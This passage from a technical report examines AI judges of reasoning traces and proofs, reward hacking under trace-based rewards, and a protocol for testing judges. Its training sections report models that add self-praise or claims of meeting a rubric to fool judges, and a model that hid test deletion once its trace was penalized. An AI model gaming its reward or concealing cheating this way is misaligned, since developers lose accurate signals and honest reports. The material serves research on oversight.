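| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model gets some credit for reporting that its proof is flawed, but much more for fixing it. The scheme still relies on the verifier, because a flawed proof presented as correct gets full marks if the verifier misses the error.

Checking a proof many times can catch errors that a single check misses. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or the system reached its limit of 16 rounds. If each check had a 10% chance of finding a flaw and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. But the same model runs every check, so an error it can't detect could pass all of them.

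Human experts graded the final results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that earned full marks had all passed the 64 checks.

### How well do AI graders match human experts?

Grading short answers automatically is nearly a solved problem. On *IMO-Bench*, an automatic grader agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers. Proofs are much harder to grade. When Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, the best model chose the right category only 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

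Their own proof grader looks far better. Its scores have a correlation with human experts' scores of 0.96 on the basic proofs and 0.93 on the advanced ones. These figures compare each model's average over 30 proofs, so many errors on single proofs cancel out. The grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines, which the models in the sorting test lacked. An AI grader can therefore be good enough to rank models but still be unreliable for judging a single proof.

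Averages can hide large disagreements between graders too. In *MathNet* (2026), human experts scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 46.8% on 35 olympiad problems, and four AI graders gave it an average of 46.0%. But the individual AI graders' scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%. All four gave GPT-5 a higher score than the human experts did.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) tests graders on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO that people made by planting errors in correct proofs. It uses quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

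Two human experts agreed at 0.76. No AI grader reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. Out of 7 points, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. The set is small, and planted errors may be harder to spot than the flaws in a typical failed proof because most of the surrounding text is correct.

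*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 ICLR paper, compared ways of using a language model to grade solutions to Putnam and olympiad problems that humans had also graded. Letting the grader reason freely before giving a score often made its scores less consistent and didn't significantly improve its performance. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure restored agreement with human grades, and often raised it above that of graders that scored immediately. The benefit was greatest for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

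This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which judges did better when they could reason first, but the tasks differ. Those judges could tell whether a short answer was right by solving the problem. Deciding whether an incomplete proof deserves 3 points or 5 also requires a consistent standard, which solving the problem doesn't provide.

The most reliable method in the ICLR paper was to compare the solution with a reference solution. It was among the top three methods for all five models and the best for three of them. More elaborate procedures, including debate, did worse. Ospanov and colleagues had more success with an elaborate procedure of their own, in which the model argues for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair the most promising grades are. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts to 0.63, from 0.45 with a majority vote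 over 16 attempts. Both methods need a reference solution, so neither would help with a new theorem.

Some graders are already better than these results suggest. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs a total of 47.0%, the same as the final human-reviewed score. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%, and Claude gave its own proofs 58.9%. The human reviewers were checking an AI jury's grades, which may have drawn their scores towards the jury's.

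### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof avoids the problem of grading prose. The writer states the theorem and every step in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. A persuasive style can't influence the kernel, and a proof with a gap fails. The certificate argument is strongest here, because a proof that passes can be trusted no matter who or what wrote it.

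In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians would have learned almost nothing from the answer "true" alone. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for a person to grade, but the Lean community certified it within a day.

A Lean file can run without errors and still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The proof is now trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it because the reasoning is valid, even though it doesn't answer the original question.

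The Riemann hypothesis already had a definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches that definition. The main theorems also use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion.

The checkers also guarded against faults in the checking software. As Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, several independent programs accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one. The programs checked an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any malicious code from the original files.

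A new research result usually has no established formal statement to compare with, so someone has to write one and check it. In MathArena's test of formal proofs, an AI translates claims from recent papers into Lean, and a human expert reviews each translation. The expert needs to understand the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than grading the proof, but a missed error in the translation would make checking the proof pointless.

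Formal checking also doesn't make a proof understandable. Alpöge wrote of publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" and plans to simplify it and explain it better. A mathematician who wants to reuse its ideas still needs a readable version, and someone will have to judge whether that version explains the ideas well.

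## What happens when models are trained on the trace score?

Rewarding traces has improved the answers of several small models. Similar rewards have also taught models to claim that their work is correct, because that is easier than producing a better answer. In this section, "quality" means a correct answer, or a good response to the user when there is no answer key. It doesn't include the soundness of the trace, and in one experiment a trace reward improved the answers while the traces got worse.

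### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for each question, a judge or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Training reinforces a high-scoring output whether it scored well because it was good or because it contained phrases the judge overrates.

In this invented example, a judge reads the trace and the answer, and gives higher scores when the trace contains self-check language such as "Let me verify this. Yes, that's correct."

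| | Without self-check language | With self-check language |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting a correct answer | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A model that gets half of its answers right and never uses such language earns an average reward of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. If it adds the language to every trace, its reward rises to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775 with no change in accuracy. If it raises its accuracy to 60% without the language, its reward rises only to 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. It would need 95% accuracy to reach 0.775 that way.

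The language also makes the judge worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers shrinks from 0.50 to 0.35, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 27% to 39%. A developer who watched only the average reward would think the model had improved a lot.

Accuracy still raises the score in both columns, so a model trained this way could keep getting better at the task, but a rising score would no longer be good evidence of improvement. Testing the judge before training might not reveal the problem, because if few of the model's traces contain the language at that point, the test mostly measures the first column.

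Training a model on a score can raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the way a reward reduces many aims to one number, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward. In the research it surveys, true quality often rises with the reward at first, then levels off and falls as training continues. Best-of-N selection, which involves no training, can show the same pattern.

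In the survey, judges that reason before giving a verdict did better on validation tests than judges that don't, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers used them as rewards. This is a reason for caution about the experiments in earlier sections. The survey also reports that process reward models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same, and that models rewarded for accurate, consistent reasoning may start to produce useless loops of self-correction. TRACE, the structural score, would probably be even easier to exploit because it doesn't measure whether calculations are right.

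### Trace rewards that improved the answers

A rise in the reward is weak evidence that a trace reward works. A better test compares the trained model with one trained the same way but without the trace reward, using a measure that was not part of the reward.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, trained models on the trace score for writing tasks. They had noticed that thinking helps models much less with writing than with math. Thinking raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on the math benchmark AIME 2025 from 24.6 to 73.9, but only from 78.2 to 79.1 on WritingBench, a collection of more than 1,200 writing tasks. The writing traces contained plenty of planning but little checking or backtracking.

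Liu and colleagues first built 3,000 training examples. One model wrote a draft, a second criticized it, and the first rewrote the criticism as its own thoughts, with prompts that encouraged phrases such as "Wait, I found that...". The self-check phrases in these examples therefore describe problems that a different model found. They kept a revision only if it raised the second model's score, so the phrases at least came before improvements by that measure.

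In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge picked out each passage where the model identified a problem and proposed a solution. A passage earned +1 if it passed three tests and −1 otherwise:

- The problem was real.
- The proposed change fitted the marking criteria.
- The final text carried out the change.

The trace reward was the average over these passages. It counted only if the finished text at least tied with a reference text, so a model couldn't earn anything for careful-looking thoughts that led to a poor result. The combined reward was:

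reward = α × answer reward + (1 − α) × trace reward

The answer reward was 1 for beating the reference and 0.5 for a tie. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.25, which in this formula gives the trace three times the weight of the answer. A text that beat the reference would then earn −0.5 if all its reflections failed, which is less than the 0 for a text that lost. But their description of α is ambiguous, and they may have given the answer the larger weight instead.

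On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B scored 71.84 at the start, 80.71 after learning from the examples, 82.22 after reinforcement learning on the answer reward alone, and 83.80 with the trace reward. The trace reward added 1.58 points, much less than the examples did. It also made the traces 20% shorter. Scores for research reports rose slightly. On a translation test, accuracy rose slightly, while fluency and appropriateness fell slightly.

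The measurement was reasonably independent, since DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the rewards, while a separate model trained for WritingBench scored that benchmark and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the others. Liu and colleagues also report a large rise in the quality of the reflections, from 0.660 to 0.805, but they measured it with the same three tests they had used for the reward, so it shows little more than that the model got better at what it was trained to do.

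Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, used a different trace reward for general requests. For each training question they had a preferred and a rejected response, and GPT-4o turned the difference into a checklist of things a good response should consider. Qwen3-30B then scored how well the trace dealt with each item, on a scale from 2 to 10. An average of 6 or less earned nothing, and higher averages earned up to 1:

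checklist reward = (average score − 6) ÷ 4

Good traces tend to come with good answers, so adding this reward directly would partly pay for the same thing twice. The method subtracts the part that the answer reward already predicts and keeps only what is left:

surplus = checklist reward − usual ratio × answer reward, or 0 if this is negative

The usual ratio is a running average of the checklist reward divided by the answer reward. Suppose a trace averages 9, which gives a checklist reward of 0.75. If the answer reward is 0.6 and the usual ratio is 1, the surplus is 0.15. The surplus has a weight of only 0.05, so it adds 0.0075 to the total. Because training compares responses to the same question, even a bonus this small can determine which of two otherwise nearly equal responses scores higher.

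The method clearly helped all five models tested, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 compared their responses to 480 requests with those of models trained the same way but without the trace reward. The models trained with the reward had win rates 7.67 to 10.92 percentage points higher than their loss rates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which can correct for response length, the gains were only 0.02 to 1.97 points.

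GPT-4.1 gave none of the training rewards, but it comes from the same developer as the model that wrote the checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such connection, also preferred the new models on the one test it judged. The final answers stayed about the same length while the traces seem to have grown, so the judges weren't simply favoring longer answers.

The gain may come more from the checklist than from scoring the trace. The checklist contains information about what people prefer in this particular response, and the main comparisons don't include a model rewarded for satisfying the same checklist in its final answer. Replacing it with one general checklist, or with an overall score for the trace, gave worse results. This suggests that the specific criteria matter, but not that the trace is the best place to apply them. *R²-Write* better isolates the effect of scoring the trace, because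 its answer and trace rewards used the same criteria.

### Better answers, worse traces

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used no AI judge in either the reward or the main test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K school math problems. The answer reward was 1 if the final number matched the answer key. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as that solution.

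| Reward | Correct answers (of 1,319) | Sound traces (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 25 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 18 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 27 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 10 |

Training on the step reward scored 10 points higher than training on the answer reward, and because the test was graded against an answer key, a judge's preferences could not have produced the gain. However, each result comes from a single training run, and scores did not rise consistently with the weight on steps, since the mixture with the least weight on steps did worse than the answer reward alone. The untrained model also had to answer without working through the problem first, which exaggerates its disadvantage.

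The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that the step reward also produced more valid traces, closer in length to the worked solutions. With the step reward, 10 of 45 traces were sound, compared with 18 with the answer reward. The step-reward traces averaged 6.5 more steps than the worked solutions, compared with 3.6 more for the answer-reward traces. Even the share of steps matching the worked solution, which the step reward was based on, was 64% with the step reward and 77% with the answer reward.

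These 45 questions are a small sample. Palandye and colleagues describe the traces as often correct but wordy, with duplicated steps and contradictions. If the pattern holds up, the step reward is the better choice for getting correct answers, but not for getting readable, consistent working.

This reward also relied on worked solutions, which are often unavailable. A worked solution gives the model much more information than an answer key, and its last calculation usually includes the answer. The experiment shows that known good steps can be useful for training, but it doesn't test a judge that has to decide for itself whether a step is good.

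### Paying for self-praise

The clearest cases of reward hacking through self-check language come from training with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one task, such as "mentions that the process absorbs heat", and a judge marks each one as met or not. The judges in these studies scored the response to the user, not a hidden trace, but the results are still relevant to trace scoring because a trace gives the model much more room to comment on its own work.

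*AdvancedIF* (2025) reports an early example. A model being trained to follow instructions started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving a high reward.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning. In the first, the small model imitated complete responses from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. In the second, the small model wrote its own responses and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both resulting models then trained on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B.

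After 600 steps on science questions, 75.2% of responses from the model trained by the first route claimed to be correct or referred to the rubric, compared with 1.7% from the model trained by the second. Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade those responses again, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. If the first model's other responses kept their scores, those with such claims lost about 0.57 each on average.

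In one task, the two models had to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first model wrote that the derivation had been presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. The second model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The judge had to return only "true" or "false" for each criterion. Tu and colleagues' experiment used similar one-word verdicts, and its weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers after reading the traces. The first judge could evidently detect missing content, since changing an instruction was enough to halve the score.

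The difference between the two routes suggests that a weakness in the judge leads to reward hacking only if the model tries the exploit, which training can then reinforce. Wang and colleagues think the larger model's responses may have contained claims of compliance, which the small model copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score, the small model found another exploit, writing outlines of answers without the content.

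In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response praised itself. They could then track the ordinary score and the bonus separately.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Instruction-following test | HealthBench (medical conversations) |
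|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Reward with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Each trained model was trained on the kind of task shown in its column. Both models trained with the bonus for self-praise ended up worse than the untrained model, so the hacking here did harm as well as wasting training. The size of the bonus was arbitrary, and a real judge's preference for self-praise may be weaker.

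On the instruction-following tasks, the hacking began at about step 478. It may have started late because self-praise was initially less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. A bonus for particular words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, took effect at about step 116. A training run can therefore appear to be going well for hundreds of steps before the model finds the exploit.

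### When a stronger judge isn't enough

Models can also exploit a judge in less obvious ways than claiming success. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for any criterion that the training judge credited by mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses.

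At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, most of the apparent new progress was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes, often crediting a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or that was on the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes.

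Even judges that apply the rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things a response should contain, so adding statements usually raised the score, even if some were false.

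A rubric for traces could easily have the same fault. A model can satisfy the criterion "The model verifies its result" on every question by including a check that could never fail. A stronger judge would still correctly mark the criterion as met, because the trace does contain a check. The drop in error detection that Zhu and colleagues found after preference training could be another case where training improves how an explanation reads more than how well it exposes mistakes.

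### Penalizing what a trace says

A developer might instead use the trace score to discourage bad behaviour. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* recounts a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. When the reward depended only on the result, the model wrote in its trace that it would delete them. When OpenAI added a penalty for mentioning the plan, the model wrote long traces that looked like honest attempts but still tampered with the tests.

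Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its trace can teach it to hide the cheating, because hidden cheating still earns the full reward. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and a pass earns a reward of 1 unless the trace mentions cheating, in which case the reward is 0. Honest attempts then earn 0.3 on average, open cheating earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1.

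The model needn't have planned to deceive anyone. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that early in training, the model sometimes made a real attempt at the problem, then deleted the tests without saying so. These traces earned the full reward, so training made them more common, and the attempt remained even though it no longer had any function. The essay presents this as speculation, but it assumes less about the model than deliberate concealment does.

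A trace with no sign of cheating is some evidence of honest work if the model hasn't been trained on the trace score. After such training, it may show only that the model has stopped writing the sentences that were penalized. Training on the score can therefore make it less useful for monitoring.

### Text that no longer does any work

Keeping the trace out of the reward avoids these incentives but doesn't ensure that every part of the trace is useful. When an answer earns a reward, training reinforces the whole trace, including sentences that had no influence on the answer. Unless something penalizes those sentences, training doesn't push the model to drop them.

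*Vestigial reasoning in RL* illustrates this with a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote its reasoning first. When Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

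The essay concludes that the model usually doesn't need its trace, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion is a little too strong. There are only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time if approvals and rejections were equally common. On that assumption, a model with 73.6% accuracy knew the answer in about 47% of cases and guessed in the rest, and one with 81.3% accuracy knew it in about 63%. The trace may still have contributed a good deal to the model's accuracy.

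Still, some of the text seems not to have contributed to the answer, and some self-checks probably don't either. If self-checks at first tended to accompany correct answers, training on final answers could lead the model to keep checking even on problems where it no longer needs to. This would fit the finding that most self-checks in real traces leave the result unchanged.

A length penalty would probably remove some idle text, but it is also a reward that depends on the trace. According to the essay, it could push models to pack reasoning into fewer words in ways that readers can't follow. A developer could truthfully say that no judge scores the content of its traces while still shaping them through penalties for length or format. Anyone who uses a model's traces as evidence needs to know about these rewards and about any monitor whose verdicts were used in training.

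### Changing the reward

The hypothetical judge from the start of this section shows how much each remedy helps. The model again starts at 50% accuracy and can either add self-check language or raise its accuracy to 60%.

| Reward | At the start | After adding the language | After raising accuracy to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict alone | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.60 |
| Average of the verdict and the answer key | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.60 |
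| Verdict counts only if the key confirms the answer | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.48 |
| Judge ignores the language | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Averaging the trace score with a verified outcome helps, but a model still gains more reward by adding language the scorer favors than by becoming more accurate. Rewarding the trace only when the answer is correct works better, because a wrong answer then earns nothing, however good its trace looks. *R²-Write* used a version of this rule that replaces the answer key with a comparison to a reference text, so it is only as reliable as the judge making the comparison.

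Rewarding verified final answers may also help keep the trace sound. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, giving the final answer just 10% of the reward weight was associated with a rise in sound traces from 10 to 27 out of 45, while accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Each reward was tested in only one run, so the result justifies testing the mixture again but not yet relying on it.

The most direct remedy is to get the judge to ignore self-check language. *AdvancedIF* added a criterion against "very verbose self-evaluation" and trained a judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. The paper reports that the added criteria solved the problem in its experiments. The rule makes sense for responses to users, who lose nothing when a model stops praising itself. In a trace, however, it could discourage real checks along with empty ones,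 or teach the model to word its claims differently.

A better rule for traces is to give credit only for checks that the judge can redo. "I have verified this" would earn nothing, while "20 + 180 + 15 = 215" could earn credit if the sum is right and tests the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a related principle to rubrics. It prioritizes criteria that a program can check and shows the AI judge only the text it needs for each remaining criterion, so irrelevant text is less likely to affect the score.

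A model could exploit this rule too, by filling its trace with correct but pointless sums, so the reward shouldn't grow with the number of checks. If the reward counts only checks that find and fix an error, a model could earn it by making errors in order to fix them. *R²-Write* could be open to this exploit, since it rewards finding real problems in the model's own drafts. Its shorter traces show no sign of this, but comparing the quality of first drafts before and after training would be a better test.

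Judges can also be required to give evidence for their scores. For their final tests, Wang, Shi and colleagues required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content, then checked that the quotation appeared in the response. This check doesn't establish that the quoted text is true. For a claim such as "I ran the code and it returned 215", the judge needs a record from the tool, because models have claimed to run programs when they hadn't. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the quotation rule only to measure results, so it is unclear how reliable it would be as a reward in training.

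### Auditing with an outside judge

Whatever the reward, a developer can have a second judge grade the model during training without using its scores for training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the model's responses to a separate set of tasks every 20 steps. A growing gap between their scores is the warning sign. A judge that always scores half a point too high doesn't affect whether the gap grows, because its error is constant.

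The audit works only if the two judges have different weaknesses. Suppose the outside judge rewards self-check language as much as the training judge in the example does. Both scores then rise from 0.55 to 0.775, the gap stays at zero, and the audit doesn't detect the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues saw something similar on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an AI judge compares responses. The model trained on instruction following with the bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained with the ordinary reward, even though it was much worse at following instructions.

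An audit should therefore include at least one measure that doesn't depend on an AI's impression, such as an answer key, a program's output or a human expert. For open-ended work, having some judges who don't see the rubric also helps, because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel with the rubric would have missed the fall in overall quality.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then compared how probable the model found those responses with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model had made what the rubric required part of its normal writing. In each of four training runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. With the weak judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest at the end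 of the run, long after the panel's scores had peaked.

An outside judge stays independent only while the developer leaves it out of training decisions. Stopping one run when the judge's score peaks does little harm. But if the developer tries fifty versions of the reward and keeps the one this judge scores highest, the selection will also favour versions that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the next audit will need a new judge.

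## How can the claim be tested?

A small team can test the claim by having one judge score the same solutions with and without their traces. An improvement can be credited to the trace only if it remains when the judge without the trace gets the same amount of computation for its own reasoning. The protocol below needs about 600 questions, an open-weight model to write the solutions, and at least one judge. "Quality" in this section means a correct answer, except in the part on open-ended work.

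### Choosing questions and solutions

The model that writes the solutions has to be open-weight because the team needs its raw traces. The team samples eight solutions to each question and keeps the question only if at least one solution is correct and at least one is wrong. It then draws one correct and one wrong solution at random. Because every question has one of each, a judge can't do well by recognizing easy questions, and plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

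The questions have to be hard for the writer. If it gets a question right 90% of the time, eight attempts will include both correct and wrong answers 57% of the time, but at 98% this falls to 15%. Questions with mixed results aren't typical, so the team should also have the judge score a random sample of all the solutions. Short free-form answers are better than multiple choice, because a lucky guess can pair a faulty trace with a correct answer.

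The judge should not help decide which answers are correct. A program can do this by comparing numbers with an answer key, running tests on code or checking a formal proof. Tu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to decide whether answers matched the key, and three of their judges were also Qwen models. This probably did little harm because the answers were short, but if Qwen2.5-72B and a judge had misread an answer in the same way, the judge's wrong verdict would have been counted as right. Answer keys also contain errors, so a person should review a sample of the answers on which every judge disagrees with the key.

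### What the judge reads

Suppose the writer answers 225 to the train question from the first section. Its trace contains the error 240 − 25 = 225, followed by "I have double-checked this." In every condition, the judge sees the question and the text in the second column.

| Condition | What the judge reads | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 225 | The baseline |
| Answer plus trace | The full trace and 225 | The total effect of the trace |
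| Masked answer | The trace, with 225 blanked out everywhere | Whether the working is informative without the result |
| Self-checks removed | The trace without "I have double-checked this", and 225 | How much the judge relies on self-checks |
| Empty self-checks added | The trace with two more such sentences, and 225 | Whether claims of checking persuade the judge |
| Neutral text | A passage on the history of timetables, as long as the trace, and 225 | The effect of length |
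| Swapped trace | The trace of another attempt at the question, and 225 | Whether the judge uses this particular trace |

Masking can mislead a good judge. With the result blanked out, the line with the slip reads "240 − 25 = ▢". The judge works out 215, finds nothing wrong and predicts that the hidden answer is correct. A low score in this condition may mean that the error is visible only in the result, not that the judge read the working badly.

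The team should remove self-checks in two separate versions, one without the sentences that only report a check and one without the calculations that the judge could redo. Each version needs a comparison with the same number of words cut from elsewhere, because gaps in a text can affect a judge's score regardless of what was removed. Du and colleagues' method of rerunning the writer could also show which self-checks affected the outcome. It would take 50 reruns before and 50 after each self-check, so a small team could do this only for a sample.

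The self-checks are added to both correct and wrong solutions, so their presence doesn't show whether a solution is correct. If adding them changes the judge's verdicts, the judge is responding to the wording.

The neutral text needs a label, such as "background supplied with the question". When Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts into traces, most judges became stricter, perhaps because the writer seemed confused. Using several passages would show whether the choice of passage matters.

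The trace can be swapped for one from another attempt that reached the same answer, which tests whether the details of the trace affect the judge's score. It can also be swapped for one that reached a different answer. If the new trace ends in 215 and the stated answer is still 225, a careful judge should detect the mismatch. A judge that accepts 225 anyway makes little use of the trace.

Two more runs test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, that would mean running the answer-only condition twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. The other run is a positive control, a condition that should help the judge, such as giving it a correct worked solution. If even that doesn't improve the verdicts, a lack of improvement from traces would be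 weak evidence that traces don't help.

### The equal-computation control

Without this control, a trace could get credit for reasoning the judge could have done itself, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Extra reasoning by the judge can have a large effect. According to *Hard2Verify* (2025), raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score for judging the steps of difficult proofs from 61.5 to 74.6.

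The core experiment therefore has four conditions. The judge sees either the answer alone or the answer plus the trace, and gives either an immediate or a reasoned verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) suggests workable token limits. Its judges had 10 tokens for a one-word verdict or up to 8,192 for a reasoned one. Models that always reason before answering can't give the immediate verdict, because they use up the 10 tokens first.

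Even if both judges can write the same number of tokens, the one that sees the chain of thought also reads thousands of tokens of trace. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) shows how much counting input can matter. Its verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, while one attempt by the solver took 5,284 tokens of output and 795 of input. The verifier therefore used as many tokens as about 8 solver attempts if only output counts, and about 19 if input counts too.

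Suppose a judge reads a 6,000-token trace and then reasons for 2,000 tokens. An answer-only judge should get 2,000 tokens of reasoning in one run and 8,000 in another. If the judge with the trace does better than the first run but only as well as the second, the trace helps, but no more than giving the answer-only judge another 6,000 tokens to reason. Token counts are only a rough measure of compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) instead matched methods by the number of arithmetic operations, which accounts for differences in model size.

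A judge may also stop long before its token limit, so the team has to record how many tokens each judge used. An answer-only judge with tokens left could solve the question several more times and compare its most common answer with the writer's.

The judge should also answer each question once without seeing any solution. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) recommends this test for models that choose among answers to questions about videos. The test separates the questions the judge can solve alone, where a trace adds little, from those where it needs help.

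### Measures

The main measure should be balanced accuracy, since raw agreement with the answer key can rise just because a judge accepts more answers as correct, as it did for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

The choice of measure also matters when someone uses the judge to compare models. As Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy*, the judge shrinks any true difference in accuracy between two models:

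measured difference = (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) × true difference

For the invented judge in the section on training, a true difference of 10 points appears as 5 when the two shares are 80% and 30%, and as 3.5 when self-check language raises them to 95% and 60%. The factor in brackets equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the judge with the best balanced accuracy shrinks differences least. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so real choices could be easier or harder.

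The other measures need a graded score, so the judge should output the probability that the answer is correct. When the judge gives a verdict without reasoning first, the team can use the probability it assigns to the word "correct". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using such probabilities in this case because they remove sampling noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the results noisier.

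- **Ranking within a question** is the share of questions on which the correct solution gets a higher score than the wrong one, with ties counting as half. A judge that becomes equally generous to both solutions gains nothing.
- **Calibration** asks whether answers rated 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct 80% of the time. One measure is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Giving 90% to a wrong answer adds 0.81, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The team should calculate this on the sample with natural proportions.
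- **Accuracy after best-of-N selection** is the share of questions on which the highest-scored of the eight solutions is correct. The baseline is majority vote.

A judge can rank most pairs of traces correctly and still select a wrong one, because selection depends only on the top score. One very persuasive wrong trace can score higher than several correct ones.

### How many verdicts the test needs

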